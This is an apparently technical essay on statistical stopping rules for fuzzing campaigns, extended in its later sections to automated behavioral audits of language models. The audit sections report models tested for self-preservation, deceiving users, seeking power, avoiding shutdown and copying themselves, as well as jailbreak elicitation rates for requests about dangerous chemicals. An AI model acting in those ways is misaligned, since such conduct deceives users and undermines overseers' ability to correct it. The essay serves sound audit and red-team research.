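Other finds are less useful as evidence about fuzzing. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in how OpenBSD handles network acknowledgements, but a bug's age doesn't show how much the code was fuzzed. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them as highly severe, which is good outside confirmation that they matter. But these counts don't show how many of the bugs were in code that fuzzers had already covered.

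Individual successes also don't tell us how often such searches succeed, because researchers seldom publish searches that found nothing. Carlini and colleagues ran Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview once each on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects. Opus 4.6 produced about 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, while Mythos Preview produced 595. Mythos Preview also took full control of ten fully patched programs. Crashes at different entry points may share a cause, so these figures aren't counts of distinct bugs, but many OSS-Fuzz targets still crash under a different kind of search.

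### A property of the method and the target together

The fuzzers' operators could still have been right about saturation despite these finds. The SQLite bug added nothing to OSS-Fuzz's residual risk because no input in that setup could trigger it, and the FFmpeg bug may have added almost nothing.

A claim of saturation therefore has to specify the program version and the search (the fuzzer, its seeds and mutations, the driver, the build options and the oracle). On solc, new mutations restarted discovery once, and new seeds restarted it again. In OSS-Fuzz projects, changes to the program can also restart it.

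Bug discovery with language models can also level off. Carlini and colleagues assigned each agent a different file, partly to avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, and their newer model found crashes where the older one had not. Their results do not show that such models find everything a fuzzer would, because many of the bugs fuzzers could find in these projects had already been fixed. To measure what each method misses, researchers would have to run both on the same program before anyone had fixed bugs found by either, and then compare the results.

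## Writing a stopping rule

An operator writing a stopping rule has to decide before the campaign begins which quantity to watch, the threshold at which to stop, the shortest acceptable run and when to check. An operator who chooses afterwards can nearly always find some measure that has levelled off and use it to justify stopping.

In practice, people often guess how long to run a fuzzer. EvoMaster is an open-source fuzzer for REST APIs, the interfaces many web services use to exchange data. In *Fuzzing REST APIs in Industry*, Arcuri, Poth and colleagues (2026) describe its use at Volkswagen and ask whether to run it for 30 seconds, an hour or 48 hours. "We have no answer for this," they write. They usually recommend at least an hour when EvoMaster has access to the API's code, but call that an educated guess. They suspect that progress may stop after five or ten minutes when it doesn't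 have the code.

### The rules in use

| Rule | Example | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time | 24 hours | The length doesn't depend on what the fuzzer is finding |
| Time since the last find | Ten minutes without new coverage | One gap is weak evidence about the rate |
| Floor on the coverage rate | Fewer than 2.5 new branches an hour | Most new branches contain no bug |
| Ceiling on discovery probability | Below one in a million per input | Greybox estimates can be far too low or far too high |
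| Share of estimated reachable coverage | 98% of the estimated total | The estimated total is often too low, which makes the share too high |

*Green Fuzzing* (Lipp, Elsner and colleagues, 2023) traces the common 24-hour campaign length to advice for researchers who compare fuzzers. Google's benchmarking service FuzzBench uses 23 hours, because running for seven days hardly changes the ranking of the fuzzers and costs far more. But a ranking doesn't show how many bugs remain in one program. With pilot runs, testers can at least fit the campaign's length to the target. *Fault Injection in OpenAPI Specifications for Evaluating Black-Box Testing Effectiveness* (2026) used them to choose ten minutes for two API fuzzers, after finding that longer runs made little difference.

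EvoMaster has an option that ends a run early if it has covered nothing new for a chosen time, such as ten minutes. This frees the machine to fuzz another API. But a fuzzer that covers six new targets an hour on average has a 37% chance of covering none in any given ten minutes. That chance falls to 5% at about 18 targets an hour, so ten minutes without new coverage is strong evidence only against rates above that.

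A rule based on the time since the last crash can stop a campaign too early or too late. In Lipp and colleagues' data, the fuzzer FairFuzz ran on the program *size* for almost 18 hours before its first crash, although it kept reaching new functions. An operator who stopped after eight hours without a crash would have missed every bug. On another program, *nm*, the fuzzer AFLSmart found its last new bug within about 16 hours, but the number of crashes rose for another seven hours because the same bugs kept causing crashes.

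The estimates from earlier sections don't depend on one gap, but they have their own errors. The Good-Turing estimate can keep a campaign running hours longer than necessary, and an underestimate of reachable coverage can end one within minutes.

### What another hour is worth

None of these rules supplies its own threshold. One way to choose it is to compare the cost of another hour of fuzzing with the value of what that hour is expected to find. If an hour costs *h*, a find is worth *v* and the fuzzer makes *r* finds an hour on average, the operator should stop when

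$$rv < h, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r < \frac{h}{v}.$$

If a machine costs $5 an hour and finding a bug is worth $2,000, the threshold is 5/2,000 = 0.0025 bugs an hour, or one bug every 400 hours. Ten machines cost ten times as much per hour and, if they don't duplicate each other's work, find ten times as many bugs, so the threshold per machine-hour stays the same.

The threshold applies to bugs, but most operators can estimate only the rate at which the fuzzer reaches new code. To convert the threshold, they need to know how often new branches led to bugs in earlier campaigns. If one new branch in 1,000 has led to a bug worth $2,000, the threshold becomes 2.5 new branches an hour. This conversion leaves out bugs in code the fuzzer has already covered, and those bugs may be a large share of the total.

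An operator who has found no bugs might want to show that the rate is below the threshold, not just estimate it. By the rule of three, doing so with 95% confidence takes 3/0.0025 = 1,200 hours without a find, at a cost of $6,000. In general, it takes $3v/h$ hours and costs $3v$, three times the value of a find, regardless of the hourly machine price. The cost rule can therefore justify stopping long before the operator has strong evidence that little remains to be found.

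The rule also counts only the bugs expected in the next hour. That is enough when the expected rate can only fall, as it does for a blackbox fuzzer, but a greybox fuzzer's rate may rise again when it reaches a new part of the program. Suppose its current rate is 0.001 bugs an hour, but it has a 5% chance during the next 100 hours of reaching a component where it would quickly find five bugs. The expected number of finds is 0.1 at the current rate and 0.25 from the new component, worth $700 together. The 100 hours cost $500, so continuing is worthwhile even though the current rate is below the threshold. However, the 5% is a guess, and an operator can always justify running longer by raising it.

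### The formal version

Siddhartha Dalal and Colin Mallows worked out a formal version of the cost rule in 1988. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a note with the same title as their paper, explains it for the case where every bug takes the same average time, 1/μ, to find. After time *t*, a share $e^{-\mu t}$ of the bugs should still be undiscovered. If testers have found *k* bugs, this implies that about $k/(e^{\mu t}-1)$ remain, each with a rate of μ. The cost rule is then to stop as soon as

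$$\frac{\mu k}{e^{\mu t}-1} \le \frac{h}{v},$$

which is Dalal and Mallows's rule with the terms rearranged. In their version, *v* is the extra cost of fixing a bug after release instead of before, and *h* includes the cost of delaying the release.

When testing stops, the expected number of bugs left is $h/(v\mu)$. With a threshold of 0.0025 finds an hour, a program whose bugs each take 1,000 hours to find on average is expected to have 2.5 left, and one whose bugs each take 100,000 hours is expected to have 250. Further testing is equally poor value for both programs, even though the second has a hundred times as many bugs left.

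The note tests the rule on simulated data with 1,250 bugs, each of which takes 50 days to find on average. Finding a bug before release saves a fifth of the cost of a testing day. The rule ends testing after 82 days, when testers have found 989 bugs and an estimated 261 remain. They are still finding about five bugs a day, which only just covers the day's cost. If each bug found saved the cost of a whole day, the formula would end testing at about day 166, with about 52 bugs left.

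The estimate of 261 matches the simulation exactly, but the test was easy. The note's data came from the same model that was then fitted to them, and its estimate of μ used the entire testing period, including days after the 82nd. The model also assumes that all bugs have the same rate, which is doubtful for real bugs, and the same assumption makes the Goel-Okumoto model underestimate the total.

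Dalal and Mallows's exact rules from 1988 required testers to know the distribution of discovery times. Dalal and Mallows (1990) studied variants for when that distribution is unknown. In *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code*, Dalal and McIntosh (1994) say that the common assumption that code stays frozen during testing is usually unwarranted, and they extend the economic approach to programs that change.

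### Three newer rules

Lipp and colleagues describe a saturation rule by three choices: a measure of progress, a time window, and the largest gain within that window that still counts as saturation. Their own measure counts only functions that a machine-learning model flags, before fuzzing starts, as likely to contain a vulnerability. The model uses warnings from static analysis tools and simple metrics such as a function's length and number of calls. The operator stops once the fuzzer no longer reaches new flagged functions.

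The paper tested the rule on 1,280 campaigns of 24 hours each, covering eight programs and eight greybox fuzzers, with windows of two to eight hours. Its headline result is a saving of 6 to 12 hours with fewer than 0.5 of 12.5 bugs missed, but results varied widely between programs. On *objdump*, with four of the fuzzers, the new rule stopped the campaign roughly 6 to 12 hours later than a rule based on crashes.

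Compared with a rule based on all functions, the new rule missed no additional bugs in 94.3% of the campaigns that found any, and it saved an average of 1.7 hours in those campaigns. In the other 5.7%, it saved an average of 9.6 hours but stopped too early and missed additional bugs. The average saving across both groups was only about 2.2 hours.

The test also favored the rule. For each program, Lipp and colleagues chose the model and cutoff that flagged the fewest functions while still catching at least 90% of those in which fuzzers had triggered bugs. An operator can't do this, because nobody has found those bugs yet. The researchers suggest training the model on older versions of the same program instead.

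In *Function Clustering-Based Fuzzing Termination*, Ding, Yang and Xue replace the flagged functions with groups of similar functions. They convert each function into a list of 768 numbers with CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, and group functions whose numbers are close together. Fuzzing stops when the fuzzer no longer reaches new groups or when the number of crashes within the groups no longer grows. In six programs, only 14 of 472 groups contained a function that crashed.

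A whole group of functions counts as covered once the fuzzer reaches one of them, so progress can appear to end while many similar functions remain untested. On the image library JasPer, the rule stopped 9.7 hours earlier than a crash-based rule but missed 3.7 more bugs on average.

Both papers report hours saved and bugs missed separately, but the cost rule uses their ratio. The table shows this ratio, calculated from the papers' results. Lipp and colleagues give the share of campaigns that missed "two or more" bugs. Each of these campaigns is counted as missing exactly two, so their rows show the best case.

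| New rule | Compared with a rule based on | Hours saved | Extra bugs missed | Hours saved per missed bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged functions | Crashes | 4.1 | at least 0.12 | at most 35 |
| Flagged functions | All functions | 2.2 | at least 0.07 | at most 32 |
| Function groups | Crashes | 4.2 | 0.69 | 6 |
| Function groups | All functions | 3.7 | 0.32 | 12 |
| Function groups | Flagged functions | 2.0 | 0.25 | 8 |

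At $5 an hour, 35 hours are worth $175 and six hours are worth $30. An operator who values a bug at $2,000 would lose money by switching to either new rule for a single campaign. The calculation changes if a later campaign finds the missed bugs. Lipp and colleagues suggest stopping early on most nights and running a 24- or 48-hour campaign on one or two weekends a month, which would catch some of those bugs. They also suggest spending part of the time saved on other security testing, such as code review.

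A third proposal uses Benford's law instead of coverage. The law describes many naturally occurring collections of numbers, in which about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Applicability of Benford's Law to Detect Saturation in Fuzzing*, suggest that numbers produced during fuzzing, such as how many bytes the fuzzer changes each time, follow this law once a greybox fuzzer is saturated. They argue that by then no seed is worth favouring and the fuzzer behaves like a random one.

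They presented this as a hypothesis to test on 29 programs with AFL++. Even if the pattern appears at saturation, it could also appear on a temporary plateau, when the fuzzer has no promising seed but is about to find one. A stopping rule could rely on the pattern only if it looked different in the two cases.

### Looking too often

Suppose an operator wants to continue as long as the fuzzer finds three or more new branches an hour, and will stop after an hour with no new branches. If the true rate is exactly three, any particular hour has a 5% chance of being empty. But an operator who checks every hour for a day has a 71% chance of seeing an empty hour and stopping a campaign that should have continued.

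Good-Turing estimates made an hour apart share most of their data, so the chance of a false stop grows more slowly with each check than it would if the estimates were independent. It still grows, because the operator stops after a single low estimate.

One remedy is to run several independent campaigns and average their estimates. Averaging four estimates halves the standard error. The spread between the estimates also shows how noisy they are, including noise from inputs that open many branches at once, which a standard formula may miss. The extra campaigns use machine time, but they also search for bugs.

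Another option is to stop only when an upper confidence limit on the discovery probability falls below the threshold. In the running example, the estimated discovery probability is 0.0012, with a standard error of 0.0005, so the 95% upper limit is about 0.0020. With a threshold of 0.0015, an operator following this rule would keep fuzzing, even though the estimate alone is low enough to stop.

A 95% limit allows a 5% chance of error at every check, so the operator has to divide that 5% among the checks. A convenient way is to double the length of the campaign between checks and halve the allowed error each time, allowing 2.5% at the first check, 1.25% at the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. *Buying with Exact Confidence* (Dalal and Mallows, 1992) derives a stopping criterion with a built-in guarantee for buyers of software testing, but it requires a known distribution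 of discovery times.

The operator can also require the estimate to stay below the threshold for a set period. This works for branches, which the fuzzer finds often, but badly for rare bugs. At 0.0025 finds an hour, there is a 97.5% chance of finding nothing in ten hours, so ten hours without a find provide little information about the rate.

Repeating a failed test creates the same problem. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) consider tests whose inputs resemble real use. Developers of safety-critical software must usually remove every known fault, so a failure during the test forces a repair. The testers must then decide how much testing the repaired program needs.

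Starting again from zero after each failure discards the program's earlier successes, but it also gives the program another chance to pass. Suppose the requirement is 95% confidence that fewer than one input in 1,000 causes a failure, which takes about 3,000 inputs without a failure. A program that fails on exactly one input in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt. If the repairs achieve nothing and the testers start again after each failure, it has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

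A more cautious tester could keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair didn't work. One failure raises the required total to about 4,740 inputs. If the failure came at input 100, the program needs another 4,640 without a failure, more than the 3,000 required by starting again. If it came at input 2,000, the program needs another 2,740, so starting again is stricter. The tester can require the larger number of additional inputs. This still assumes the repair didn't make the program worse, and further failures would require a new calculation.

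### A rule written out

For a blackbox fuzzer that costs $5 an hour, the written rule might be:

1. The species are branches in one version of the program, tested with a specified driver, set of seeds and sanitizer.
2. The threshold is 2.5 new branches an hour, based on one $2,000 bug per 1,000 new branches in earlier campaigns.
3. The campaign runs for at least 24 hours and at most 192.
4. The operator checks after 24, 48, 96 and 192 hours, and stops early only if the upper confidence limit is below the threshold. The allowed error starts at 2.5% and halves at each check.

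Suppose the fuzzer has 100 singletons and 50 doubletons after 48 hours. The estimated rate is 100/48, or 2.1 new branches an hour, but the upper limit at this check is 2.7, so the campaign continues. After 96 hours, it has 110 singletons and 60 doubletons. The estimate is now 1.1 and the upper limit is 1.5, so the operator stops.

The extra 48 hours cost $240. If the rate fell steadily from 2.1 to 1.1 new branches per hour, the fuzzer found about 77 new branches in that time, worth $154 at the assumed bug rate. The operator therefore paid a modest net price of about $86 to avoid relying on a single low estimate.

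The minimum run time should be based on earlier campaigns on similar programs. If one of them had no crash for 18 hours and then found several bugs, a six-hour minimum is too short. The rule also needs a maximum run time because its stopping condition may never be met. Attanayake and colleagues, for example, plan to extend their week-long campaigns to at most two weeks if singletons still don't equal doubletons.

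For a greybox fuzzer, the operator would have to replace the estimate in step 4. The mean local estimator with clusters is the safest tested so far. It estimates the probability of a discovery per input, so the threshold would have to be in the same unit. Because it tends to overestimate, the campaign would often run until the maximum.

The operator should also check that the fuzzer is still testing the program properly before trusting any flat curve. At Volkswagen, some login tokens expired after five minutes. Unless the fuzzer renews its token, the API could reject every later request, and discovery would stop for a reason unrelated to saturation. Arcuri and colleagues also found that EvoMaster was ignoring the example inputs engineers had written for it, because the files describing the API were invalid. Planting a crash that the fuzzer should trigger easily can reveal some of these problems.

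### What to change next

When the rule ends a campaign, the operator can still spend money on searching the same program in a different way. The code that the fuzzer never reached is a good place to start. If the fuzzer missed a whole component, a new fuzz driver (often called a harness) or better seeds may reach it. If the fuzzer covered nearly everything, a sanitizer that detects other kinds of error, a different fuzzer or a code review is more promising.

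The cost rule applies to these changes too. If rewriting the driver takes an engineer a day and costs $800, the new driver has to lead to at least 0.4 more bugs found on average to pay for itself. The same $800 would buy 160 more hours of the old campaign, which would find fewer than 0.4 bugs once its rate is below the threshold.

Any such change gives the fuzzer a new input distribution, so the operator should start a new frequency table with its own minimum run. Including the old inputs would dilute the new estimate, as happens when a greybox fuzzer adds a seed. The operator should still keep the list of known bugs to avoid counting old bugs as new finds.

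## Applying the estimates to an automated behavioral audit

A fuzzer can record which branches each input ran, so a fuzzing team gets its frequency table with little extra work. An automated behavioral audit produces transcripts, and the operator has to build the table from them. How the auditing tool searches then determines whether the estimates are meaningful.

### How the tools search

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the open-source tool that produced the transcripts given to some of the AuditBench agents. A separate auditor agent takes each seed instruction, invents the user, writes the target model's system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation) and simulates any tools the target calls. A seed instruction might be to play a wealth manager whose files show that tomorrow's update will make the target favor risky investments for every client. If the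 target refuses, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. A judge scores the transcripts on dimensions such as self-preservation or deceiving the user, and researchers use the scores to choose which transcripts to read first.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds and a filter that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Anthropic has since handed development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit. It has also released an add-on that runs audits with the target's real system prompt and surrounding software. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, dates the handover and the release of Petri 3.0 to May 2026. According to the tool's current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a full default audit runs more than 170 seeds for up to 30 turns each and typically takes a few hours.

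Bloom, another tool from Anthropic, measures how often one named behavior occurs. Its agents work out what the behavior would look like, invent scenarios that might elicit it, run them and score the transcripts. The main result is the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10 for the behavior.

| Published audit | Scenarios | Runs per target |
|---|---|---|
| Petri, 14 targets | 111 seeds, each with five auditors | 555 |
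| Petri 2.0 | 181 seeds, each with two auditors | 362 |
| Bloom, 16 targets | Generated for one behavior at a time | 100, repeated three times |

Bloom tests for behaviors that someone has already named, so it can't discover new kinds. After Petri has found a behavior once, 100 Bloom scenarios aimed at it will show whether the target does it regularly. The resulting rate applies only to scenarios designed to elicit the behavior, so it can't replace the behavior's count in the frequency table.

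*Petri 2.0* reports average scores for each target, but no discovery curve and no stopping criterion. In Meridian Labs' default setup, the audit ends when every seed has run. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) do list diminishing returns in coverage as a possible reason to stop searching for harmful prompts. When they doubled their limit of 1,000 prompts, they added only two findings to the first 47.

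### From transcripts to a frequency table

A Petri auditor chooses each message after reading the target's last reply, so the turns in a 30-turn run are not independent draws. Whole runs are much closer to independent, because the agents work in parallel and each starts fresh. If the operator picks the seeds at random from a large pool, the runs resemble the inputs of a blackbox fuzzer, and the simpler estimators apply.

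That ends when researchers read the transcripts and rewrite the seeds, as Anthropic encourages them to do. The search then learns from its own results, like a greybox fuzzer. An operator can keep both advantages by exploring freely at first, then freezing the setup and counting only the runs that follow:

1. Fix the target version, the auditor, the judge, the turn limit and the pool of seeds. Draw seeds at random and run each one once.
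2. Define a finding in advance, such as a judge's score of at least 7 out of 10 on a harmful dimension, confirmed by a person who has read the passage.
3. Group the findings into kinds according to a written rule.
4. For each run, record which kinds it showed. If the target tells the same lie in six rewound branches of one run, that run still counts once.
5. Count the singletons, the doubletons and the runs that contain at least one singleton.

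The third step has no counterpart in fuzzing, where the compiler can number the branches. The judge's dimensions would be easy to use as kinds, but they are too coarse. Meridian Labs supplies only 38, and a few of those describe good behavior, so the discovery curve would level off below 38 however many ways the target could misbehave. The operator needs finer kinds and must decide, for example, whether an invented citation and an invented test result are one kind or two. Either answer is defensible, but an operator who decides after seeing the estimates can make the audit look as complete as they like.

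### A worked case

Suppose an audit of 400 runs, each with its own seed, has found 31 kinds of troubling behavior. Fourteen are singletons, which come from 11 runs, and five are doubletons.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds per further run | 14/400 | 0.035 |
| Chance that the next run shows a new kind | 11/400 | 0.0275 |
| Kinds not yet seen, at least | (399/400) × 14²/(2 × 5) | about 20 |
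| Share of kinds found, at most | 31/51 | 61% |
| New kinds in the next 100 runs | 14 × 0.25 − 5 × 0.25² | about 3 |

The audit is not saturated. It should find a new kind about every 29 runs, and reaching 95% of the estimated 51 kinds would take roughly 1,150 more runs, nearly three times as many as the operator has already done.

The rate is fairly reliable, with a standard error of about 0.012. The estimate of 20 unseen kinds is much less certain, with a standard error of about 14. An operator can report with some confidence that the audit was still finding new kinds when it ended. The 61% figure is better left out or given with a range.

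How readers group the behaviors affects the estimate at least as much as chance does. Suppose a second reader decides that four of the 14 singletons are unusual wordings of kinds that at least three other runs had shown. The audit has then found 27 kinds, ten of them singletons, and the lower bound on unseen kinds drops to ten, so the audit has found at most 73% of all kinds. The two readers disagree about only four of the 400 transcripts. The estimate depends almost entirely on the 14 singletons and five doubletons, which total 24 sightings, few enough for several people to read and sort them all.

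The choice of sampling unit can change the result even more. In the published Petri audits, several auditors ran the same seeds. If the 400 runs had come from 200 seeds with two auditors each, a kind that only one seed can provoke might appear in both of that seed's runs and count as a doubleton. Suppose this explains three of the five doubletons. Counting by seed then gives 17 singletons and two doubletons, and if nothing else changes, the bound rises from 20 unseen kinds to 72. The 72 is only a rough figure because it depends on just two doubletons. But an operator who plans to write new seeds should still count by seed, because a second run of an old seed gives little information about what a new seed would find.

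Changing the pool of seeds requires a new table, just as changing the fuzzer does. Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on the proportion of seeds that could plausibly elicit each behavior, which it calls largely arbitrary. The number of kinds and the estimates based on it also depend on that proportion. When Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, several targets took less unprompted initiative, apparently because they no longer noticed the opportunities to misbehave.

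### Counting theorems and meanings

Researchers have tested unseen-species estimates on language models, but the tests discussed here used things that are easier to count than audit findings, and none was a published audit.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimated how many mathematical theorems a model can name. They asked each of nine models 30,000 times to list 20 theorems, checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, and counted names that led to the same page as one theorem. They then used a smoothed version of the Good-Toulmin series to estimate how many theorems each model would name in 100 times as many answers. The older GPT-3.5 had named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 compared with 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 compared with 1,189). They conclude that ranking models only by what they have already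 produced can put them in the wrong order.

The method was tested by hiding half, two thirds or three quarters of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions closely matched the actual counts. But these tests extrapolate to at most three times the visible data, while the published totals extrapolate to 100 times. For a sample of 600,000 answers, the theoretical guarantee for this kind of estimator reaches only about 13 times the sample size.

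Some of the estimated totals are also inconsistent. Li and colleagues counted only items called "theorem", then repeated the count with a wider set that also includes lemmas, laws and formulas. For DeepSeek-V3, the estimated total is 241 for theorems alone and 203 for the wider set, which is impossible because the wider set contains all the theorems. The same problem occurs with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and with Mistral-7B in a parallel experiment on diseases, where the estimate is 1,723 for diseases of particular body parts and 1,276 for all diseases. An operator could reasonably trust the method to predict what doubling an audit would find, but these results do not support using it to estimate how many kinds of behavior a model has in total.

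Clearer prompts and longer lists raised both the number of theorems found and the estimated total. The estimated total therefore applies to one way of prompting the model, just as a fuzzer's species richness applies to one search. Li and colleagues add that the method suits items that a machine can check and tell apart. They say it would be hard to apply to proof techniques, because one proof may combine several and there is no reliable way to label them automatically. In this respect, kinds of misbehavior are more like proof techniques than theorem names.

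McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, worked with much smaller samples. They asked five small models the same question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. If *k* meanings appeared in *n* answers, the basic estimate of the total is

$$\hat S = \frac{kn}{n-f_1},$$

which divides the number of meanings seen by the estimated sample coverage. Five meanings with three singletons in ten answers give an estimate of 7.1. When every answer has a different meaning, the formula divides by zero. McCabe and colleagues then switch to an estimate based on how similar the answers are to each other, and in all other cases they take the larger of the two.

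Nobody knows the true number of meanings, so they tested the method indirectly. They used it to correct an estimate of entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings, and compared the result with entropy calculated from 100 answers. On four sets of questions, their correction had a lower average error than the two alternatives for every model. On biomedical questions answered by Mistral-7B, for example, the mean squared error fell from 2.04 without correction to 0.73. This is good evidence that ten answers miss a lot and that a correction helps, but weaker evidence that the method counts meanings accurately. Rare meanings add little to entropy, so a method can get entropy nearly right while missing many of them.

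The researchers also took the grouping as given. They note that a grouping step that fails to recognise rewordings would raise the estimate. The same error doubled the bound in the worked case.

### Forecasting a behavior that has not appeared

The species estimators use only behavior that has appeared at least once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to use runs in which the behavior did not appear. A model that refuses a dangerous request would usually comply in a small share of repeated attempts. This share, called the query's elicitation probability, can differ enormously between two queries that both produced a refusal.

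The method estimates this probability for every query in a test set and looks at how the largest values grow with the number of queries. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, Jones and colleagues assume that

$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants *C* and *k*, which they fit to the ten highest values in the test set. Suppose the worst query in 100 succeeds once in a million attempts and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000. The exponent has shrunk from −6 to −4, or by a third. If it shrinks by another third for each further factor of ten, the worst query in 10,000 succeeds about once in 460 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 60.

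They tested this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. They used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the extreme ones.

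Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which researchers can read directly from the model's output probabilities. In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

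Another experiment is closer to a behavioral audit. The researchers gave a model up to 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no system prompt in the test set had made the model prefer the bad answer, forecasts of the worst case were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. But choosing between two written options is much simpler than a 30-turn conversation with tools.

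An auditor could use the method for a specific behavior that has not appeared in any run, but estimating an elicitation probability for each of 400 seeds with 100 repetitions would take 40,000 runs. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping queries once they are unlikely to have one of the highest probabilities, which would avoid many of these runs. The forecast also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test set, so in an audit it applies to more seeds of the same sort, but not to requests from ordinary users or from an attacker who adapts to the model's refusals.

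### When an audit finds nothing

If an audit shows no troubling behavior, there are no singletons or doubletons, so Good-Turing and Chao's bound both give zero. The only evidence is the number of clean runs. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strong that evidence is. The paper is a single-author preprint from a security company's research arm, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary and mostly restates the rule of three.

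Kaur calls it false certification when a target that misbehaves at some rate *p* passes every run. Keeping the probability of this below 5% takes 299 clean runs if *p* is 1%, and 29,956 if *p* is 0.01%. The second figure is about 175 times the size of a full default Petri audit, so a clean audit of ordinary size can rule out common misbehavior but gives almost no evidence about behavior that appears once in 10,000 runs. In Bloom's published results, for instance, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.00 for encouraging users' delusions. Even if all 300 runs were clean, the rule of three would only put the rate below 1%.

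The 5% is not the probability that the model is unsafe, which also depends on what the operator believed beforehand. Kaur therefore compares two hypotheses, a high rate *p* and an acceptable rate half as large. After *n* clean runs, the odds in favor of the high rate have changed by the factor

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n.$$

With *p* at 1%, the 299 clean runs divide the odds that the model is unsafe by about 4.5. Dividing them by 100 takes 915 clean runs, the number Kaur suggests for a regulator who starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. With *p* at 0.01%, the same regulator would need 92,097. These numbers depend heavily on treating half the high rate as acceptable. If a safe model were instead defined as one that never misbehaves, 459 clean runs would be enough at 1%.

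Kaur also reports that at a 1% rate, 520 clean prompts are stronger evidence than one observed failure. At that rate the operator should expect about five failures in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate, only somewhat weaker. Both results count in the model's favor, so the comparison is not a reason to prefer clean audits to audits that find something. For rates below about 0.13%, a single failure is the stronger evidence, and it points towards the higher rate.

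### What counts as one trial

All these numbers assume independent trials, and Kaur's most useful advice for auditors concerns how to count them. Prompts written from the same template tend to succeed or fail together. If they come in groups of *m* with correlation ρ inside each group, the usual approximation for the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Groups of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 reduce 1,000 prompts to the equivalent of 294. Petri's runs come in groups because several auditors share each seed. Nobody has published the correlation, but if it were 0.5, clean results from the two published designs would give these limits:

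| Design | Runs | Runs per seed | Effective runs | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 555 | 5 | 185 | 1.6% |
| Petri 2.0 | 362 | 2 | 241 | 1.2% |

The smaller audit would provide more evidence because it used more seeds. Anthropic has found that models are good at turning one seed into 20 variants, but doing this creates groups in the same way. Extra judges don't add trials. Three judges gave each Petri 2.0 target 1,086 scores, but these came from only 362 transcripts. Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in the formulas is a rough approximation, and recommends also reporting an interval from a model that includes the correlation.

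Published results don't always let readers work out how often a user would receive a harmful response. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four flagged cases among 328 prompts, with five sampled responses for each prompt. Kaur points out that the card gives the number of flagged prompts but not the number of flagged responses.

Kaur counts an entire adaptive search campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each after reading the previous reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or seed and no memory of the first. By this standard, one Petri run is one trial, however many turns and rewound branches it contains. If researchers keep rewriting the seeds in response to what they read, the entire audit is one trial.

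One trial can still be strong evidence if the search is good. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a campaign elicits the behavior from a model that has the problem, and $q_0$ the probability that it does so from an acceptable model. A clean campaign multiplies the odds of a problem by $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. With $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, one clean campaign divides the odds by nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 entries to match that at a harm rate of 0.1%. If $q_0$ is 0.85 instead, a clean campaign divides the odds by only 1.5, because the search elicits the behavior from nearly every model, whether or not it has the problem.

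To measure $q_1$, an auditor has to run the same search on a model known to have the behavior. If $q_1$ were 0.58, the success rate with the best AuditBench tool, and the search never raised a false alarm, one clean run would divide the odds by 2.4. Five independent clean runs would divide them by 76, but AuditBench's runs tended to miss the same behaviors, so five clean runs would reduce the odds considerably less.

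## Which assumptions fail for language models

Chao's bound implies that the audit of 400 runs that found 31 kinds of troubling behavior has found at most 61% of the kinds it could find. That figure depends on assumptions about the target, the auditor and the judge. Several of these assumptions already cause trouble in fuzzing, but a target that reacts to being tested is largely a new problem.

| Assumption | In fuzzing | Usual error in an audit's estimate of what remains |
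|---|---|---|
| Species are distinct | Holds for branches, doubtful for bugs | Too high if readers split kinds, too low if they merge them |
| Every find is real | Mostly holds | Too high |
| A find recurs when the tester repeats the input | Mostly holds | Too low if the operator discards finds that don't recur |
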